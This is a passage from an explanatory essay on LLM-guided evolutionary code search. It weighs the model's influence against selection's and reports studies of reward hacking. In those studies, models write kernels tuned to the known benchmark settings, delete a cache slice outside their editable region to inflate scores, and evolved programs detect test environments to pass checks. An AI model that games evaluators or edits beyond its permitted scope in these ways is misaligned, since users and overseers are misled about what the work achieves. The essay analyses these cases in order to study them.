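### Traits that the score ignores

The odds formula leaves an unscored trait exactly where it started, because *a*/*b* is 1. Such a trait can still become more or less common when the model's edits add or remove it. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates this effect from selection. Here it is with the labels that *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) gives its two terms:

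Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) [selection] + E(*w*Δ*z*) [transmission].

Let *z* be 1 for a program with the trait and 0 for a program without it, so the average *z̄* is the trait's share of the population. The relative fitness *w* is a program's number of children divided by the average, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between child and parent. The selection term is positive when programs with the trait have more children. The transmission term measures how children differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of children. The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average.

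In the first round of the stacking example, the exploit's share rose from 1% to 9.2%, and the selection term accounts for all 8.2 points. For an unscored trait, *w* has no systematic relation to *z*, so the selection term is zero on average and only the transmission term can move the share. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that language models tend to steer programs towards familiar structures. If so, a bias towards a structure that doesn't affect the score would act through the transmission term. *Towards evolutionary predictions* describes the equivalent in biology, where theory predicts that without selection, only mutation bias makes separate populations evolve in parallel.

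Suppose edits add an unscored trait, such as printing a progress message, to 2% of the programs that lack it and remove it from 8% of the programs that have it. The share stops changing when additions equal removals:

0.02 × (1 − *z̄*) = 0.08 × *z̄*, so *z̄* = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 20%.

At equilibrium, 200 programs in a population of 1,000 would have the trait, and each round 16 would lose it and 16 others would gain it. The starting program doesn't affect this equilibrium, but it affects how long the search takes to reach it, because each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. In short runs, the user's template can therefore matter more than the model's equilibrium. After six edits, the median that Pelleriti and colleagues found on mathematical problems, the chance of having the trait would be 9% if the starting program lacked it and 63% if the starting program had it.

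The 20% is also an average over many runs. In one run, the first program to make a large improvement may happen to print progress messages, and most of its descendants will inherit them. FunSearch strengthens this effect whenever it restarts an island from a single program. A user who looks at one database might therefore find the trait nearly everywhere or almost nowhere, and could not infer much about the model's usual behaviour from either result.

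Many traits have some effect on whether a program is selected. For example, a progress message makes a program slightly longer, and FunSearch favours shorter programs within a cluster. The next table combines selection with the model's edits for two proposers. Both remove the trait from 8% of the programs that have it, but one adds it to 2% of the programs that lack it and the other to 0.2%. Each round consists of selection followed by one edit to each survivor. The table shows the percentage of programs that have the trait after editing, once that percentage has settled.

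| *a*/*b* | Proposer that adds the trait at 2% | Proposer that adds it at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1.1 | 41% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% |

When selection strongly favours the trait, the tenfold difference between the proposers disappears. When the trait is neutral or harmful to the score, most or all of the difference remains, although a harmful trait stays rare with either proposer. Weak selection can also have a large effect if it continues long enough, as the rows near 1 show. A 10% advantage doubles the share for the first proposer and multiplies it by about eight for the second.

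These figures assume fixed rates, which is doubtful for a language model that reads earlier programs in its prompt. Suppose the first proposer adds an unscored trait to 2% of programs when no stored program has it, and this rate rises steadily to 12% as the trait spreads to all of them. The share of stored programs with the trait would then settle at 45% instead of 20%. With the same ten-percentage-point increase, the second proposer would reach 26% instead of 2.4%. In that case, the model's tendency to copy what it reads would matter more than its tendency to invent the trait.

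## What do experiments show when they vary the model or the selection?

The rates in these calculations are invented. To estimate the real influence of the model and of selection, researchers need experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. They have switched selection off, run different models in the same loop, and given one model different objectives or search methods.

### Mutation without selection

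Without selection, only the model's edits can change which programs appear, so only the transmission term of the Price equation remains. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan and colleagues gave a model a program, asked for a changed version, and accepted any valid program it returned, without scoring it. They put that program into the next prompt and repeated the process for 300 steps.

The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. The team reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the arrangement of conditions and loops but replaces specific actions, directions and tests with placeholders. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the left, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

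The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, combining 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, fewer than 20 skeletons appeared in 300 steps, and the median was about ten. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting programs, so the programming language allowed much more variety than the model produced.

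Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from one starting program:

| Instruction asks for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| a program that is "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| (classical random mutation) | about 270 | about 143 |

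Instruction-following explains part of this, since a model asked for a small mutation can comply by swapping "left" for "right". But 300 small changes in varied directions should still take a program far from its start, and these chains kept returning to programs they had already visited, often alternating between two. Selection can't be the cause here, and the same tendency could explain Pelleriti and colleagues' finding that searches restore deleted lines.

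The wording of the instructions had a large effect that was hard to predict, and instructions with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results. Differences between models were also large. In a smaller test of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 skeletons. The models ranked in largely the same order across four wordings, which suggests that the tendency depends on the model as well as the prompt. This ranking is tentative because the test had only one chain per combination of model and wording. The whole study used one small programming language that the models would have seen far less often in training than Python.

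The experiment shows that a language model can have stable tendencies of its own when its whole job is to edit a short program. The model kept writing the same arrangement of conditions and loops, but this structural bias is no evidence that it would cheat on a test, flatter a user or hide an aim. The experiment did not measure any of the four propensities.

### Different models in the same loop

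Selection might erase such differences, since the same rule discards every model's weak proposals. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models in the same loop to see how far their results diverged. In each of 30 generations, the loop drew parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring higher scores, and prompted the model for ten offspring. They used eight tasks, two each in planning routes between cities, writing prompts, finding equations that fit data, and designing rules for packing items into bins. All the models began each task with the same population.

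After one generation, the models' average scores, on a scale normalised to 100, ranged from 44.5 to 56.9. These scores were close partly because all the models started from the same population. After 30 generations under the same selection rule, the scores ranged from 59.3 to 81.6, so the gap between the best and worst models had grown from about 12 points to 22.

General ability accounts for part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured it by taking each model's best answer from 12 attempts without evolution. GPT-4o scored highest on that measure, at 53.3, and finished the search at 77.4, while Mistral-24B-Instruct started at 42.8 and finished first, at 81.6. The team's "local refinement rate", which is how often a model's valid offspring scored higher than the parents in its prompt, was a better predictor. Adding this rate to a regression that already included ability and the size of edits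 raised the variance explained from 20% to 37%, and ability was no longer significant. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict performance.

The regression is partly circular, because a model that improves on its parents more often will almost inevitably climb higher. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The team paired models that had similar ability but different refinement rates, then replaced a growing share of the better refiner's offspring with the other model's. Scores fell steadily on 60-city routes and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. Since the selection rule stayed the same, the change of model must have caused the fall. It's less clear that refinement was the reason, because swapping models changes more than the refinement rate.

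How well a model worked as a mutation operator depended on the task. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, ranked second to last on routes and first on equations. The gap between cheap and expensive models that Georgiev and colleagues found inside AlphaEvolve also depended on the problem. The models in the larger study are old (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were among the strongest), and each ran only twice per task, so the sizes of these gaps may not hold for current models. But the study is direct evidence that the choice of proposer matters even when the evaluator is shared.

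### One model, different objectives

Changing what the search rewards can also change the result when the model stays the same. *AgentBreeder* (2025), by Rosser and Foerster, describes an evolutionary search over scaffolds that combine several model calls. The search found safer scaffolds when it selected for capability and safety, and vulnerable ones when it selected for capability and a lack of safety. A model's safety training evidently doesn't determine the safety of what it helps to evolve. But the experiment compares objectives rather than models, so it provides little evidence about how much the proposer matters.

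In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) took a mathematical problem on which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They rewrote the evaluator to accept a wider class of functions and make them easier to optimise. With the new evaluator, three different search methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

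This supports the advice to examine the evaluator before the model. It doesn't show that repeated selection produced the improvement, because one of the three methods selected only once, when it picked its best program at the end.

### Evolution against plain sampling

That method, plain sampling, sends a model the same prompt many times, scores every program that comes back, and keeps the best. It never puts those programs into later prompts, so improvements can't accumulate. If evolution's results come mainly from repeated selection, evolution should beat plain sampling easily.

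Gideoni and colleagues compared plain sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and matched AlphaEvolve's published results on two. In an earlier abstract, in *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported eight rather than four for the ShinkaEvolve comparison, but the full paper's figure is the one to use.

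A second baseline showed the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully. This is close to an evolutionary loop without score-based selection. The baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve on four.

These comparisons have weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. It also divided its calls among three Gemini 2.5 models, two of them cheaper, while both baselines used only the strongest, so the models differed as well as the search method. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Results in other fields are mixed. On ten heuristic programming problems, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, plain sampling matched or beat a purpose-built system on only two, while the version that included earlier programs in the prompt did so on six. Including earlier attempts can evidently help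 even when they aren't selected by score.

Some of the improvement credited to selection may come from the prompt. Sakana AI attributes ShinkaEvolve's efficiency to the way it samples parents, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and chooses among models. But its default prompt for circle packing states the record to beat, 2.635, and suggests placing larger circles at the centre and smaller ones at the edges. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with that prompt, it reached its best known result in all three runs. When they removed most of the hints, it did so in one of three. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that it is risky to compare search methods that use different prompts.

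The sampling results weaken the claim that selection is mainly responsible for evolution's scores, because they show what the model can write without selection. If one in 2,000 programs written from the task description alone scores at least as well as evolution's winner, then 8,000 samples will include such a program 98% of the time. If only one in a million does, 8,000 samples will include one less than 1% of the time, and a search needs some way to build on partial successes. So when plain sampling matches evolution, the model could already reach the winning score without many rounds of selection.

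Plain sampling still includes one severe round of selection, because it keeps only the best program. The baselines therefore weaken the case for accumulation over many rounds, but not the argument that an evaluator will pick out a rare, high-scoring exploit, since that can happen with sampling too.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

Comparisons between evolution and sampling usually let each method generate the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that this favours evolution, whose prompts contain earlier programs and grow during the run. Using logs from 600 runs across five tasks and three search methods, they calculated that one evolutionary proposal uses about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. They then removed programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators and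 compared evolution with sampling at the same number of tokens.

The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so a value of 1 means evolution had no advantage. Each range covers the three search methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
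| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling a model-serving system | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

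Oved and colleagues describe evolution's usual advantage as often "an accounting artifact", but the correction in their own figures seems smaller than that phrase implies. Comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal programs lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Removing exploits had a much larger effect in the one case where evolution had seemed to win by a factor of five, reducing that ratio to 1.02.

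A small percentage can also matter. In the 26-circle example, the simple grid scored 2.541, less than 4% below the record of 2.635, so a 4% advantage on such a problem could separate a layout that anyone might try from the best one known. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving then, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so these margins are lower bounds.

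The last column may matter most to the dispute between model and selection, because it shows that the contribution of selection depends on the model. On the task of planning data transfers, repeated selection added almost nothing for GPT-5 mini and more than 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so no single figure can describe how much the model and selection each contribute. Selection adds little when a model already writes good programs on the first attempt, but it may add a lot when the model is weaker or more erratic.

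### What happens inside a run

Pelleriti and colleagues built a dataset, EvoTrace, from their 121 runs, so that a search can be resumed from an earlier point and taken in a different direction. They chose 36 points at which a run had found a new best program, and for each one they sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but the median reply recovered 76% of its score, so a good score is easier to repeat than a particular program. However, the parent program in the prompt may already have scored nearly as well as the new best, in which case a reply that changed little could recover most of the score.

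They also tested how much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept the structure fixed, and tuned the constants with a standard numerical method, using 24 evaluations per program. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In those 13 cases, the remaining improvement required neither the language model nor the selection of its proposals. Individual changes to a program's architecture still had about 1.5 times the odds of raising the score, but models proposed them less often than changes to constants.

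A program can score higher without being better. Pelleriti and colleagues ran held-out tests on the best programs for the competitive programming problems. Two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that gains on the visible tests did not carry over to the held-out ones. On one problem, the programs from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the visible tests, but on the held-out tests OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

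In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) reports a similar gap between the score and the held-out result. A single model, GLM-4.7, designed algorithms that find recurring patterns in DNA. Smith compared ten versions of a loop, each run ten times for 15 iterations, with the best of 15 independent sessions. Seven versions failed to beat the independent sessions that used a simple prompt. The most elaborate version, which required written hypotheses, predictions and explanations of errors, did worse than independent sessions and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

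The version closest to a mutation prompt clearly performed best. It contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, a starting program and the last attempt, and it averaged 0.89, compared with about 0.85 expected from the best of 15 sessions. The advantage disappeared on held-out data, where the loop's best program scored 0.874 and the best independent program scored 0.876.

Smith concludes that systems like AlphaEvolve are right to rely on sampling and external selection. The ten versions varied the prompt rather than the selection rule, so they don't test that conclusion directly. Each independent session also used about a million tokens and could search the web, so it isn't very comparable to a single proposal from a mutation operator.

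### Hard problems

The case for evolutionary search is strongest on problems where a first attempt rarely gets far. One example is the kissing number problem, where the aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one so that all touch it. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines reached only 438. The researchers had expected an iterative method to do better on this problem, because models tend to write out a known construction instead of extending it.

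But ShinkaEvolve, which does select by score, reached only 402 on the same budget as the baselines. Selection alone evidently doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's result, which may also be partly due to a larger budget and more expert knowledge in the prompt. Evolution had its steadiest advantage over sampling on the Heilbronn problem, but Pelleriti and colleagues found that tuning the constants of one mid-run program raised its score to 0.886, when the full run had reached only 0.521. Some of what evolution adds on this problem could be numerical tuning that a conventional optimiser would do with less compute.

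Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite Tsoukalas and colleagues, who found that a very simple evolutionary system rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. But a simple evolutionary system still builds on its earlier attempts, so this is evidence against complicated search methods rather than against repeated selection. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give plain sampling and evolution the same model, prompt and large token budget on a problem like the kissing number.

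## Do evolved programs cheat without a model that intends to cheat?

Oved and colleagues had to remove programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators before they could compare evolution with sampling. The model might have written these programs on purpose, or it might have produced them by chance and selection kept them because they scored well. Both cases count as reward hacking. Evolutionary searches produced cheating programs long before language models could write code, which shows that selection can lead to cheating even when the mutation operator has no intentions.

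### Cheating before language models

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and favouring the versions that pass more tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests only checked that the output was in order, and an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One mutated program deleted those files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and all the others. In a third project, a limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

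Another account describes a real case similar to the circle-packing program that stacks its circles on one spot. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search returned one with every atom at the same point. The physicists' energy model did not exclude this arrangement.

Evolution without a language model can produce something that resembles evaluation awareness. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying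 when they received those inputs.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage. Random mutation and selection had produced these programs, though anyone who saw only the final versions might have suspected deliberate deception. A program that behaves differently under test is therefore weak evidence about the intentions of whatever wrote it.

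These accounts show that selection can produce cheating from random edits, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions because they were interesting. They do give a reason to expect frequent cheating, since exploiting a loophole tends to be simpler than doing the task. A simple exploit is more likely to appear among random edits, so selection can act on it early.

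Even a random operator supplies some variants more often than others. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The robots often spun their way towards it instead of steering, and far more controller settings produce spinning than steering. Spinning also worked better at high speeds, so selection probably contributed too.

### Three models and 22 kernel tasks

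If selection can produce cheating from random edits, it might also do so from a language model's edits, whatever the model's tendencies. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) argues that it does. The study used three frozen models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to speed up 22 kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Ten came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

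The search loop was about as simple as an evolutionary search can be. It stored one program at a time. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model proposed a replacement, and the loop kept the replacement only if it scored higher. The evaluator ran each kernel in a few settings, usually three, such as three grid sizes. It measured the speed in each setting as a fraction *f* of the most that the hardware could sustain. With three settings, the score was

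*S* = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any output was wrong.

The model's prompt contained the task description, an explanation of this formula, the current program, and the speed and correctness of earlier attempts in each setting. If three correct attempts in a row came close to the best score without beating it, the prompt also included an instruction to try a structurally different approach. Gallego ran the held-out test only on the final program, using a setting outside the scored ones. Kernels received details such as the grid size while running, so their code could detect which setting it was running in. The task description required code that would work for any setting.

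Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel that beat the starting program by at least 5% on the score. Sixteen of those 53 kernels did not beat it by 5% on the held-out test. Gallego sorted the 16 failures by cause. The last two columns give the speed of one example relative to the starting program:

| Cause of the failure | Wins | Example | Scored settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
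| Tuned to the scored settings | 9 | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong in a setting that the search never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Strategy overfitted to the scored data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sorting | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | Opus 4.7, wave equation | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The first example, sumcheck, is a step in some cryptographic proofs. The kernel multiplies *d* functions together and adds up the results. Every scored setting had *d* = 2. In round four, Opus 4.7 added a branch for that case, with the arithmetic written out instead of looped, and left general code for every other value of *d*. The score eventually rose to 8.14 times that of the starting program. The held-out test used *d* = 3 and a different number system, so the kernel used the general code and ran 10% slower than the starting program.

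In the lookup example, Gemini wrote code for a second number system, but the search never ran that code, and one constant in it was slightly wrong. The bucket-sorting kernel assumed that data would be spread evenly across the buckets, but the held-out data was concentrated in a few of them. The wave-equation kernel was a genuine improvement, but it couldn't speed up the held-out setting because the hardware was already near its limit there.

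Claude Fable 5, a language model, assigned the causes using written rules, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model, which hadn't seen the first grades, agreed on the cause in 15 of 21 cases, including five that had passed the held-out test. It agreed on whether the case was gamed or benign in 18 of 21.

It is debatable how many of the 16 failures count as cheating, since programmers often write a fast branch for a common case. In the held-out setting, eight of the kernels ran 3–12% slower than the starting program, and four ran at about the same speed. Only four of the 53 wins (8%) failed badly. Of these, one ran at roughly a third of the original speed, another at roughly a quarter, and two gave wrong outputs. But the task asked for general code, and a user who looked only at the score would have expected an eightfold gain on sumcheck that disappeared at *d* = 3.

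### Did selection alone produce the gaming?

Gallego concludes that "selection pressure alone produces the gaming, without requiring intent". The study gives good reason to doubt that intent is necessary, but it does not show that selection alone is enough.

A run of about 12 proposals gives selection little to work with. Eleven of the 53 winning kernels were either tuned to the scored settings or wrong in an unscored one. If each proposal independently has a probability *p* of introducing such a flaw and surviving, then

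1 − (1 − *p*)¹² = 11/53, so *p* ≈ 2%.

The models must therefore have written these flaws into at least one proposal in 50. A random operator could delete a line that often, but it would almost never write a working branch with its own optimised arithmetic within a dozen attempts. Selection could keep the specialised code only because the models readily wrote it.

The kinds of failure also differed between models. All six of GPT-5.5's failures were kernels tuned to the scored settings, compared with two of Opus 4.7's six and one of Gemini's four. If the kind of failure didn't depend on the model, all six of GPT-5.5's would be of this kind only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was picked out after the fact. Still, selection can't easily explain the difference, because the selection rule was the same for every model.

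Individual tasks show the same pattern. On sumcheck, GPT-5.5's kernel was 10.1 times as fast as the starting program in the scored settings and still 4.28 times as fast in the held-out one. On another task, multiplication in a number system used in cryptography, Opus 4.7's kernel fell to 0.34 times the starting program's speed in the held-out setting, while the other two models' kernels were more than four times as fast as the starting program.

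Each model ran only once per task, so some of these differences could be luck. To check, Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs. On sumcheck, the new kernel was again about 11% slower than the starting program in the held-out setting, but for a different reason. The model had optimised multiplication only in the scored number system, and the kernel had no branch for *d* = 2. On the multiplication task, the second run found no improvement. Gallego takes the repeated sumcheck result as a sign that the task and the selection pressure cause the gap. However, a stable habit of Opus 4.7 would produce the same result, and GPT-5.5's success on sumcheck fits this explanation better.

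The study lacked two controls that would have helped. A random mutation operator would show how much gaming arises from selection without a language model, and a model that rarely cheats as a coding agent would show whether that propensity carries over when the model is used only to mutate programs.

In two cases, the model's written explanation indicates that it had worked out which settings would be measured and written code for them. When Opus 4.7 added the sumcheck branch, it described *d* = 2 as "the benchmark case". GPT-5.5 justified a branch in a physics simulation by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

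Opus 4.7's failure on the multiplication task looks different. The model rewrote a shared routine to use a small lookup table. Each thread used the routine three times in the scored settings but 15 times in the held-out setting, which exhausted the processor's fastest memory. No line of the code checked which setting it was running in, and the model never mentioned the held-out setting in its reasoning over ten rounds. A model's reasoning can omit things that influenced its code, but ordinary optimisation with incomplete feedback is enough to explain this failure.

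Gallego also concludes that rules in the prompt don't prevent gaming. The sumcheck description banned fixing such values in advance, and Opus 4.7's kernel satisfied this rule by reading *d* while running and branching on it. But no prompt banned treating the scored settings differently, so the study didn't test whether a direct rule would work. In ImpossibleBench, a direct rule nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating.

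### Removing the held-out setting from the prompt

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake. Four winning kernels, two by Gemini and two by GPT-5.5, contained a branch written for that setting. These kernels passed the held-out test, so Gallego counted them among the 37 successes. With the eleven flawed kernels above, they make 15 of 53, or 28%.

Gallego then ran all three models on the three tasks twice, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out setting removed from them. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels had a branch for the held-out setting. After the removal, none of those four model-task pairs produced such a branch.

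This result is some of the clearest evidence that the proposer influenced the outcome. The search never ran the held-out setting, so branches written for it could not raise the score. They appeared because the prompt had mentioned the setting.

After the removal, GPT-5.5 did write one branch for a held-out setting, a 32-byte length on a hashing task. Neither the prompt nor the evaluator had revealed this length. The model probably used it because it had learned in training that the length is standard in a published signature scheme. Its kernel handled all the lengths well and passed the held-out test.

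The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether the leaked information made kernels look better than they were. Seven of the nine kernels passed the held-out test with the original descriptions, and eight passed after the removal. Gallego emphasises GPT-5.5's kernel for Kyber, an encryption scheme, which got worse. The other two models' Kyber kernels got better. The table gives their speeds in the held-out setting relative to the starting program:

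| Model | Held-out setting named | Held-out setting removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Each cell had one run, so chance could explain any of these changes in speed. The disappearance of the branches is more convincing because it happened in all four cases and has an obvious cause.

### A bound that holds for any proposer

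Gallego also proves a limit on how far a search can inflate a program's score. The limit holds for any proposer, whatever it knows or wants. Suppose the evaluator scores programs on *N* settings drawn at random from a larger population, and the score can vary over a range *B*. A program's true score is its average over the whole population. If the evaluator returns *k* bits of feedback during the search, then with probability at least 1 − β, no program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

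*r* = *B* × √{[(*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / (2*N*)}.

The proof counts the programs that the search could reach. Apart from its own random choices, a proposer can base its next program only on the feedback so far. With *k* bits of feedback, there are at most 2^(*k*+1) programs that it could submit, and in principle someone could list them all before drawing the settings. For any one program on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on *N* random settings exceeds its expected score by more than *r*. Adding these chances over the list gives the bound. The proposer's motives don't matter, because the list includes every program it might submit.

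With three settings, the bound is too loose to be useful. If ten rounds each return a single bit (keep or reject) and β is 5%, *r* is 1.33*B*, which is more than the entire range of the score. The real search returned speeds to many decimal places, about 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which raises *r* to 14.9*B*. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings with single-bit feedback and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback. The bound also assumes randomly drawn settings, but the kernel tasks used a fixed set.

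A second theorem shows that inflation is possible even with single-bit feedback. Suppose there are *m* equally common types of setting, and a program can detect its type and perform better or worse by an amount σ. A proposer can sort the types into pairs and use one comparison per pair to find out which type is more common among the *N* scored settings. Its final program performs better on the more common type in each pair and worse on the other. The program's true score doesn't change, but its measured score rises on average by at least

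(σ/8) × √(*m*/*N*).

With 48 settings, 12 types and the largest possible σ, six comparisons inflate the score by at least 3% of its range on average, and by about 14% in Gallego's simulations.

Neither theorem predicts what a real proposer will do, because the upper bound also applies to a model that never cheats and the second result describes a proposer designed to cheat. The theorems do support Gallego's advice to limit what the feedback can reveal instead of relying on the proposer's intentions, but they don't show that selection caused the 16 failures.

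### A missing slice in a search for cache rules

A simpler exploit appeared three times in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A language model stores intermediate results for every piece of its input in a memory called the KV cache. For long inputs this cache can grow larger than the model, so engineers look for rules that discard the less useful entries. Poudel and colleagues searched for such rules with OpenEvolve, using a Qwen3.5 model with about 35 billion parameters to propose candidates.

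In two of four runs of 500 rounds, the best program kept the whole cache when it was supposed to discard 88% of it. It scored 95.6 on a test of retrieving information from long texts, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. The original code arranged the entries so that the *k* most important came last, and then took a slice containing only those *k*. The model had deleted the slice, a few characters at the end of one line, and the evaluator didn't check how many entries remained. When Poudel and colleagues restored the slice, the two programs' scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

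The same deletion appeared in a separate run of 1,500 rounds. At round 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored about 91. By round 1,264, a program without the slice, scoring about 96, had replaced it. This time, comments in the file marked the deleted code as outside the editable region, but OpenEvolve did not enforce that limit.

It isn't clear whether the model knew about the limit. Poudel and colleagues say nobody had told it, because OpenEvolve's default prompt never mentioned the limit. But the file in the prompt contained the comments, and elsewhere they describe a prompt that asked for changes to the editable region. They expect reasoning models to respect such limits more often and advise using them, but they didn't test this. The model in the 1,500-round run had its reasoning switched off.

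Chance could easily explain all three deletions. If the model dropped the slice by mistake once in 1,000 proposals, the mistake would appear in 39% of runs of 500 rounds and 78% of runs of 1,500 rounds, which fits what happened. Selection would then keep the mistake, because it raised the score more than any legitimate improvement available. The long run also contained another edit outside the permitted region, which cut a data structure from 22 fields to five. Poudel and colleagues report no gain in score from that edit, so the model seems to have edited outside the region even when there was nothing to exploit. Unlike the sumcheck branch, the deletion of a slice could also come from a random operator.

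These observations don't rule out that the model understood the evaluator and deleted the slice on purpose. The program would look the same either way, so without a record of the model's reasoning, we can't tell from the code whether the deletion was deliberate.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

Georgiev and colleagues had the same problem when they used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in their evaluators instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator relied on unreliable judgements from a cheap language model. Others arose because an evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

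For example, suppose a function must be positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, but the evaluator checks only *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20π*x*) − 0.5 passes because it equals 0.5 at each of those points, but it equals −1.5 halfway between them. If large dips below zero improve the score, a search will tend to find functions like this.

Such a loophole might not come from the language model. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that are themselves search algorithms. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and it may try millions of candidates. A model could write a sensible numerical optimiser that then finds the gaps between the checked points. The cheating would come from the program's own search, which neither the model nor the outer loop directs step by step. Georgiev and colleagues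 don't report how often loopholes appeared or whether the choice of model affected them, so we can't tell how often they arose this way.

After ranking functions exploited a counter, Bérczi limited their input to a fixed list of measurements from the current state and withheld the history of the run. He also added a test that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Fixing the evaluator in this way has the advantage of working whether the model used the counter by accident or on purpose. The next loophole may still depend on the model, because whoever writes the evaluator has to anticipate what kinds of programs the model will write.

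### Telling chance, recognition and intent apart

A cheating program could have three explanations. The first is chance variation, in which the model writes an edit without recognizing that it exploits the evaluator, and selection keeps the edit because it scores well. The second is recognition, in which the model works out what the evaluator measures and writes code to suit it, possibly believing that the user wants this. The third is intent, in which the model also understands that the edit defeats the purpose of the score and writes it anyway to get a higher score.

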